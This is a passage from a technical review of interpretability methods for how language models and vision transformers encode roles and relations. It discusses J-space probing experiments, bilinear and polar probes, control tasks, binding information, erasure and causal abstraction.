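Dawlah and colleagues tested directly whether J-space contains roles. They used three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, of which only the last had training to follow instructions. Their 2,400 sentences came in families of four that varied who did something and who came first. After each sentence, they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" In one family, the model's answers were:

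| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The log-odds are positive whenever the doctor does the treating, whichever noun comes first. Unlike Zhou's texts, the families include passive sentences, so a method that detected only word order would fail on half of the sentences.

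The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the role of one of the two people from the activation at the end of the sentence. They gave the probes the whole residual stream, its J-space component (built from 16 J-lens vectors), or everything except that component. As a control, they also used 16 random directions. Guessing would be right half the time:

| What the probe received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
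|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The probes got little from J-space. They did slightly better with 16 random directions, which on average contain only 16/5,120, or about 0.3%, of the squared length of a Qwen activation. The difference was less than two percentage points in the Gemma models, so the more important result is how much worse the probes did with J-space than with the rest of the stream.

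A linear probe might miss roles that J-space encodes as tensor products, since finding the role of any given filler can require multiplying parts of the activation. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tried probes that could do this multiplication, but accuracy on J-space stayed close to chance.

The probes were near-perfect on the whole stream only when they were trained and tested on the same pairs of words. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested them on a third, such as driver/passenger, accuracy at the position of the noun was only 59–64% for the whole stream and 51–52% for J-space. At the end of the sentence, the probes did worse than chance whatever input they received, which the researchers attribute to the design of the test.

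The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a general direction meaning "the one who acts", rather than a separately learned feature for each noun in each role. But two pairs may be too few for a probe to learn what different agents have in common. In Qwen, the 16 random directions transferred better than the whole stream (71% against 59%), even though the whole stream contains all the information in them.

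### Changing the answer without changing the roles

To find out whether a direction in the activations controls roles, Dawlah and colleagues needed to distinguish changing a model's answer from changing whom it represents as the agent. In the doctor's family, the average log-odds are 8.56 when the doctor does the treating and −1.69 when the lawyer does, a gap of 10.25.

An intervention that adds 1 to the log-odds in all four sentences makes the model more likely to answer "doctor", but the gap is still 10.25, so its answers depend on the roles as much as before. An intervention that makes the model represent the doctor as the agent in every sentence should instead raise the log-odds mainly where the lawyer was the agent. For example, if they rose from −1.69 to 3 there and stayed the same elsewhere, the gap would shrink to 5.56.

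The researchers looked for the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's preference for naming one person over the other. Pushing Gemma-3-12B along this direction raised the log-odds by 0.94, and pushing it the opposite way lowered them by 0.99. A random push of the same size had almost no effect. The larger Gemma model also changed its answers, but Qwen didn't show this two-way effect. In all three models, this preference changed no more than it did with a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef.

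This negative result is less informative than it looks, because the direction for "doctor" came from measuring what makes the model more likely to answer "doctor". This is close to how the J-lens finds its vector for that word, and it isn't surprising that such a direction promotes an answer without reassigning the roles.

A check on the method also failed. When Dawlah and colleagues swapped the J-lens components for two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", the probability of the new word rose by less than half a percentage point in every model. They changed only one layer at one position, while the experiments on Claude had changed many layers and every position. They acknowledge that this intervention may have been too weak to affect roles.

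The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions from the activation at one position. If J-space matters for roles in particular, this should damage answers about who did what more than answers about which person matches a professional cue. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing these directions at the noun lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on the other task stayed at 92%. Removing random directions did almost no damage, and two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the J-lens directions at the end of the sentence had no such effect.

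In Qwen, removing J-space activity barely affected accuracy on roles. The result for Gemma-3-12B is harder to interpret. Removing the activity at the noun lowered its accuracy on roles from 88% to 74%, but accuracy on the other task fell too, and the two tasks weren't equally difficult to begin with. Of the three models, one had clear damage, and only Qwen clearly had none at either position. The model with clear damage was also the only one that was both large and trained to follow instructions, so either its size or its training could explain the damage.

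A probe can't find roles in J-space, yet removing J-space damages them. This may be because the model needs both J-space and the rest of the activation to represent a role. If J-space supplied "doctor" and the rest supplied "the one who acts", removing either would damage the binding, though neither would contain it alone. A relation between the two components would then carry the role. This is only a possibility, and it would have to explain why the other task survived.

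### What a bag of concepts would mean for conscious access

Information is *access-conscious* if it is available for reasoning, speech and controlling action. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare J-space with this kind of consciousness and take no position on whether models have subjective experience. One property they list is that we can recombine access-conscious information in new ways. Their experiments on this property replaced one concept at a time, so they didn't test whether J-space can distinguish two arrangements of the same concepts.

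How much a "bag of concepts" would matter depends on the claim being made about the workspace. Butlin and colleagues think the evidence strongly supports the claim that models have a *set* of representations with special access to report and reasoning, and a set can have that access without recording roles. They are less sure that these representations form a unified *stream*, which might build up a coherent picture of the current situation. A real absence of roles would count more heavily against a stream, because a picture that left out whether the dog or the cat was doing the chasing would hardly be coherent.

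It would also separate J-space from the grammatical workspace that Dehaene and Naccache attribute to humans. But their basic criterion for access is that a system can select a piece of information and make it available for flexible use, and this criterion doesn't mention grammar. None of their proposed tests of consciousness concerns roles.

Models can also report roles in the ordinary sense. Gemma-3-27B-IT, which Dawlah and colleagues studied, answered 99% of the questions about roles correctly. A model may not need to hold the whole relation in its workspace to do this. A question such as "Who treated someone?" already specifies the role, so the model only has to retrieve "doctor". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues note that attention lets a model retrieve information from earlier positions, which reduces how much its workspace has to hold at any moment.

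Roles might also enter J-space only when the model is asked about them. In Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, words such as "adjective" and "past" appeared in the readout of a passage when a question before the passage asked for the property they name. They were absent when the question asked only for the next word, even though the model's prediction depended on the same property. Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles after each sentence, but their probes used activations from the sentence itself, which the model computed before it read the question. Putting "Who treated someone?" before the sentence would show whether J-space then records who did the treating.

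## What can probing and intervention establish about how a relation is encoded?

A probe can miss a relation that the network does encode, so Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that could multiply parts of an activation together. A probe can also detect a relation that the network doesn't use.

### What a probe's formula can detect

Suppose two words have tags x and y, each either +1 or −1, and the words belong to the same fact if their tags match. A linear probe that receives both tags calculates ux + vy and answers "same" if the result is above a threshold. A bilinear probe multiplies the tags instead:

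| x | y | Same fact? | Linear score | Bilinear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | u + v | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | −u − v | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | No | u − v | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | No | −u + v | −1 |

No choice of u and v lets the linear probe detect sameness, because the scores of the two matching pairs add up to 0, and so do the scores of the two other pairs. Detecting sameness would require both matching scores to be above the threshold and both other scores to be at or below it, which would make the first total larger than the second. The same limitation applies to longer vectors, where the linear probe is u·x + v·y. The bilinear probe is xᵀWy, where the matrix W sets the weight of each product of a number in x and a number in y.

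Linear probes are better at some other relations. If x and y are the heights of two mountains, x − y is positive whenever the first is taller, whereas the product xy is the same in either order. A bilinear probe can also detect order when the vectors have at least two numbers. If (3, 1) represents a dog and (1, 2) a cat, the score x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is 5 with the dog first and −5 with the cat first.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) compared these probes on vision transformers, which split an image into small patches and compute a vector for each one. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, they trained the probes to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, a bilinear probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". From the middle layers onwards, it did better than a linear probe. It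 also did better than a probe that first guessed which object each patch belonged to and then compared the guesses.

The probe's 90% accuracy could partly reflect distance, since two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured the effect of distance in the related model DINOv3. For patches of the same large object, the probe's average probability of "same" fell from 0.74 when they were at most three patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling two objects apart if they were of the same class, such as two dogs. These results show that the probe relied partly on nearness and class to judge whether patches belonged to the same object.

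Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that earlier studies may have missed some relations between words because they joined two vectors end to end or subtracted one from the other. They favour the bilinear form, and find that language models encode the properties of directional relations, such as "is a kind of", only moderately well, but better than those of symmetric relations, such as "is a synonym of".

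Comparing probes is more informative when the models also differ in what they can do. Some models that learn a fact in one direction can't answer questions about it in the other, which is called the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compares an affine map, an offset and a bilinear probe on models that learned facts about families. In a model without the reversal curse, the bilinear probe became much more precise in the middle layers.

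### Distances, angles and syntax

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the *structural probe*, which recovers a sentence's grammar from the distances between its word vectors. Linguists can draw the grammar as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", both "dog" and "cat" link to "chased", so each noun is one step from the verb and two steps from the other noun. The probe learns a matrix B for which:

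‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors, and the left side is the squared distance between them after multiplication by B. To predict the tree, researchers join all the words using the shortest possible links.

Suppose B moves "chased" to (0, 0), "dog" to (1, 0) and "cat" to (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as the tree requires. For "The cat chased the dog", the two nouns could swap places without changing any of the three distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the number of steps between every pair of words determines which words are linked, and vice versa. A perfect set of distances would therefore give the links but not their direction.

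Hewitt and Manning's second probe uses vector lengths to predict each word's depth in the tree. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains that these depths identify which of two linked words depends on the other. But "dog" and "cat" both depend on "chased" and are equally deep, so the two probes together can't identify the chaser.

The *polar probe* adds angles. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained a matrix so that the differences between linked words point the same way for the same grammatical relation and are perpendicular for different ones. In the example, "dog" minus "chased" is (1, 0) and "cat" minus "chased" is (0, 1). If (1, 0) is the direction for subjects, the dog is the subject. Swapping the nouns makes the cat the subject.

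The polar probe scored 0.95 at distinguishing types of grammatical relation in language models, and the structural probe scored 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The polar probe scored 0.50 on an untrained model, so it wasn't creating the result by itself. However, the trained models' original vectors scored 0.80 without any probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is because word classes such as nouns and verbs form clusters, which would make some differences between word vectors point the same way however the words are related in the sentence.

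The grammatical subject of a sentence isn't always the one who acts. In "The cat was chased by the dog", the subject is the cat, but the dog does the chasing. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested relations of meaning, including who follows or helps whom, in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. Their texts mixed active and passive sentences in random order, then listed the people in a fixed order. The researchers probed the vectors at that list, so the distance between names in the sentences couldn't explain the result.

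In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the probe's distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the correct distances across five kinds of text, including some about family trees and spatial layouts. The correlation for the type of relation was about 0.5 to 0.7. Both correlations were near zero in an untrained model. The score for who did what to whom fell by more than half when the texts included two more people.

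The polar probe subtracts one vector from another, but this doesn't show that the model compares them. Suppose the vector for "dog" contains a feature for subjects, the vector for "cat" contains one for objects, and the vector for "chased" contains neither. The differences between the verb's vector and each noun's would then point in the right directions, even though each noun's vector already revealed its role. Researchers could test whether the comparison matters by training a probe on single vectors and seeing if it does just as well.

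The 2026 study also reports that adding a relation's direction to the vector of the correct person shifted the model's answers, which is evidence that the direction plays a causal role. But changing one person's vector changes both that person's own features and the vector's relations to everyone else's vectors, so the result is consistent with either one carrying the relation.

Both probes also make systematic errors. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that the probes tend to link words that are close together. Their accuracy at linking a subject to its verb was about 40 percentage points lower when the two were three words apart. The probes did much better than the original vectors overall, but no better on very deeply nested phrases.

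*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored the structural probe separately for each of about 40 grammatical relations. The usual distance between the related words and the variety of head words (the words that others depend on) predicted most of the differences in score between relations. The probe recovered links between verbs and objects better than links between verbs and subjects. An average score for "syntax" can therefore hide weaker recovery of the verb-subject link, which matters for identifying the chaser.

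### What the probe may have learned by itself

A flexible enough probe could compute who chased whom even if the network had stored only the words and their order. Researchers therefore want to know how much of its answer the probe computes rather than reads from the network.

Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019. In these tasks, each word gets an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 3 and "cat" always 7, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a hypothetical probe that scores 95% on roles and 90% on arbitrary labels is less convincing than one that scores 92% and 50%. A low control score rules out memorisation, but the probe could still be computing the relation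 by a general rule that the network doesn't use.

Memorisation is a problem when probing for relations between words. Cao and colleagues describe a study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who trained a probe to judge whether one word is a more general term for another, as "animal" is for "dog". The probe was right over 90% of the time when its training had included the specific word but not the general one, but less than 60% of the time, close to chance, when its training had included neither.

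Other researchers measure how complex the probe has to be. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the accuracy of probes of different complexity instead of reporting only the best score. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov counted how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. If the relation is easy to read from the vectors, a simple probe can learn it from a few examples and the message is short. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers never settled how to trade off a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

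### Binding information

A probe might also identify the objects in a scene partly by detecting their features. If an image contains something red and something square, a guess that it contains a red square will often be right. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of binding that excludes correct guesses of this kind.

Suppose an image shows either a red square and a green circle, or a red circle and a green square, with equal probability. Both images have the same four features, so a list of the features leaves one bit of uncertainty about which color goes with which shape. A vector that encodes only the features has none of this binding information, and one that always identifies the image has one bit. If the best guess from the vector is right 90% of the time, the vector has about 0.53 bits.

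In general, let O be the list of objects present, F the list of features present and Z the network's representation. The binding information beyond the features is:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

I(O; Z) is how much Z reduces our uncertainty about the objects, and I(F; Z) is how much it reduces our uncertainty about the features. We can subtract the second from the first because the objects determine the features. The same definition works for the chase if we treat "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased" as the objects, and "dog", "cat", "chaser" and "chased" as the features.

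Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large network, so Huang and colleagues estimate them with probes. A probe's average error, in bits, is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty. Their images each contained 18 objects, with 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects and 7.0 bits about the features. Given DINOv2-Large's summary vector for the whole image, bilinear probes had errors of 22.0 bits for objects and 1.6 bits for features. The estimate is therefore (39.9 − 22.0) − (7.0 − 1.6) = 12.5 bits, out of a possible 32.9.

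| Probe | What it received | Binding information beyond features | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary vector | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Bilinear | Summary vector | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Four-layer network | Summary vector | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention, then bilinear | All patch vectors | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

A poor object probe makes the estimate too low, but a poor feature probe makes it too high, because the formula subtracts the information about features.

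The linear result is evidence against a simple conjunctive code in the summary vector. If the vector had a clear direction for each combination, such as "red square", a linear probe should have found it. The bilinear probe multiplies parts of the same vector together. Huang and colleagues also tried a bilinear probe with one set of weights for everything red and another for everything square, which measured how well the red part matched the square part. Its error was only 2.4 bits higher than with separate weights for each combination, so much of the code seems to follow a general rule for combining colours and shapes. Huang and colleagues call the code conjunctive, but we could equally describe it as a relation between two parts of one vector.

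They also prove that binding information can't increase from one layer to the next. The image already contains all of it, and later layers can only preserve or lose it, though they may make it easier to use. We therefore can't determine how the network encodes a relation from the amount of information in a vector alone. We also have to specify which kinds of probe could extract that information.

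### From decodable to used

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure what is decodable, which may include information the network itself can't access. *Erasure* tests whether the network depends on the information a probe detects. Researchers find the directions from which a linear probe can detect a property, remove them from the activations, and check whether the network's behaviour changes. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe detects a property is a poor guide to how much removing that property affects a language model's predictions.

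Erasure can miss a relation for the same reason that a linear probe can. No linear probe can detect whether two tags of +1 or −1 match, so a method that erases only what linear probes detect would leave the tags unchanged. The model could still match them, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use sameness. Erasure can also make a model seem to use a feature that it doesn't use. If the direction for "dog as chaser" overlaps with the one for "dog", removing the first could make the model worse at questions about who was chasing because it also removes some of the information about the dog.

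Li and colleagues used their probe to estimate the part of each patch's vector that shows which object the patch belongs to, then shuffled those parts among the patches of an image. The network's score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving every patch of an object the average of that object's correct parts raised the score to 37.0%. These results are better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because shuffling kept the values in the image but moved them to the wrong patches. However, the estimated part may also contain other features, and Li and colleagues say that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

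### Similarity analysis

Cowley and colleagues used a version of similarity analysis to compare water words with temperatures. The method checks, without training a probe, whether items with the most similar vectors also stand for the most similar things. Choosing the measure of similarity in advance avoids Newman's objection that some relation will always match.

Eight items make 28 pairs, but their similarities aren't independent, because changing one vector affects seven of them. An ordinary significance test would wrongly treat them as independent. Researchers therefore shuffle the items and count how many shuffled orders match at least as well as the real one, as Cowley and colleagues did. This test can't show much with very few items. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match that no other order equals would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

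The choice of shuffle also matters. Suppose four of the eight items are hot and four are cold. In both arrangements, hot items resemble one another and cold items resemble one another, with no finer pattern. The match is then perfect for every shuffle that keeps the two groups intact. These make up 1,152 of the 40,320 possible shuffles, or about 3%, so the match would pass the usual 5% test. Someone might conclude that the vectors encode an order of temperatures when they encode only "hot" and "cold". Shuffling items only within each group would expose the mistake.

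Even after the stricter test, a symmetric measure of similarity can't show who is chasing whom, and the network may never compare the vectors.

### Causal abstraction

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used *interchange interventions* in their experiments with Ann and the pie. In this method, researchers copy part of a network's activity from one run into another, then compare the network's answer with the one a proposed algorithm gives after the same swap. If the answers agree for enough inputs, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description of the steps that produce the network's answers.

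Sutter and colleagues studied a task in which a network receives two pairs of items. It has to answer "yes" if both pairs contain matching items or neither does, and "no" if only one does. For A, A, B, C, the answer is "no", because only the left pair matches. One possible algorithm first checks whether the left pair matches and stores the result. To test for this step, researchers could replace the stored result in the run on A, A, B, C with the one from a run on D, E, F, F, where the left pair doesn't match. Neither pair would then count as matching, so the answer should change to "yes".

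The network might spread the stored result over many neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map*, which re-expresses the activations so that a few numbers correspond to the result. They swap those numbers and convert everything back to neuron activations. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. They mainly assume that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that each layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the whole input from the activations, carry out the proposed algorithm itself, and choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

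Their experiments showed the same problem in practice. In one task, a language model is given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm perfectly predicted the effects of swaps in untrained language models that couldn't do the task. In the task about sameness, it predicted over 80% of the effects in an untrained network.

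The flexible maps did much worse on names absent from their training data. This suggests testing maps on new names as a safeguard, since a map that has found a real step in the computation should work for those too. Linear maps followed the model's progress during training more closely. Sutter and colleagues take this as a hint that the model encodes the step linearly, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. In some cases, a linear map also scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may perform part of the computation themselves.

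In the dog and cat example, an unrestricted map could make the same network fit both an algorithm with conjunctive features and one that compares two vectors. A successful swap is better evidence if the map is simple, fails on an untrained network, and works for animals and verbs that the researchers didn't use to find it.

Even a simple map can leave it uncertain what carries the relation. In the earlier example, two networks receive (3, 1) for the dog and (1, 2) for the cat. One compares the first numbers, and the other treats any animal whose first number is above 2 as a chaser. A linear map can re-express the first numbers as a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. Changing only the difference, to −2, swaps the two first numbers, so both networks would now treat the cat as the chaser. To tell the networks apart, researchers would have to change the sum and keep the difference.

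### Which results would favour each carrier?

Some competing accounts predict the same result for every test described here because they describe the same mechanism. For example, matching tags can be described as "two features and a rule for comparing them" or as "a relation of matching". Other accounts describe different mechanisms, but the present tests can't always distinguish them.

| Carrier | Result that would favour it | Result that would count against it | What the tests can't separate |
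|---|---|---|---|
| Relation sign | Replacing one vector changes chasing to feeding for new pairs of animals, without changing their roles | The replacement works only for the animals used to find the vector | A stored vector for "capital of" and the same vector calculated afresh from France and Paris |
| Conjunctive feature | Removing "dog as chaser" impairs only the processing of dogs as chasers | A general rule predicts the feature from how the network represents other animals and roles | Separately learned features and composed ones, if all the combinations are perpendicular |
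| Relation among representations | Changing one vector relative to the other reverses the roles, but shifting both together doesn't | One vector determines the answer whatever happens to the other | Matching tags as a relation, and the same tags as two features with a rule for comparing them |
| Operation in the reader | Changing the weights, but not the items' vectors, changes which things the model treats as related | Changing only the activations changes which relation the model applies | A relation that is absent from the vectors, and one encoded in a form that no probe has tested |
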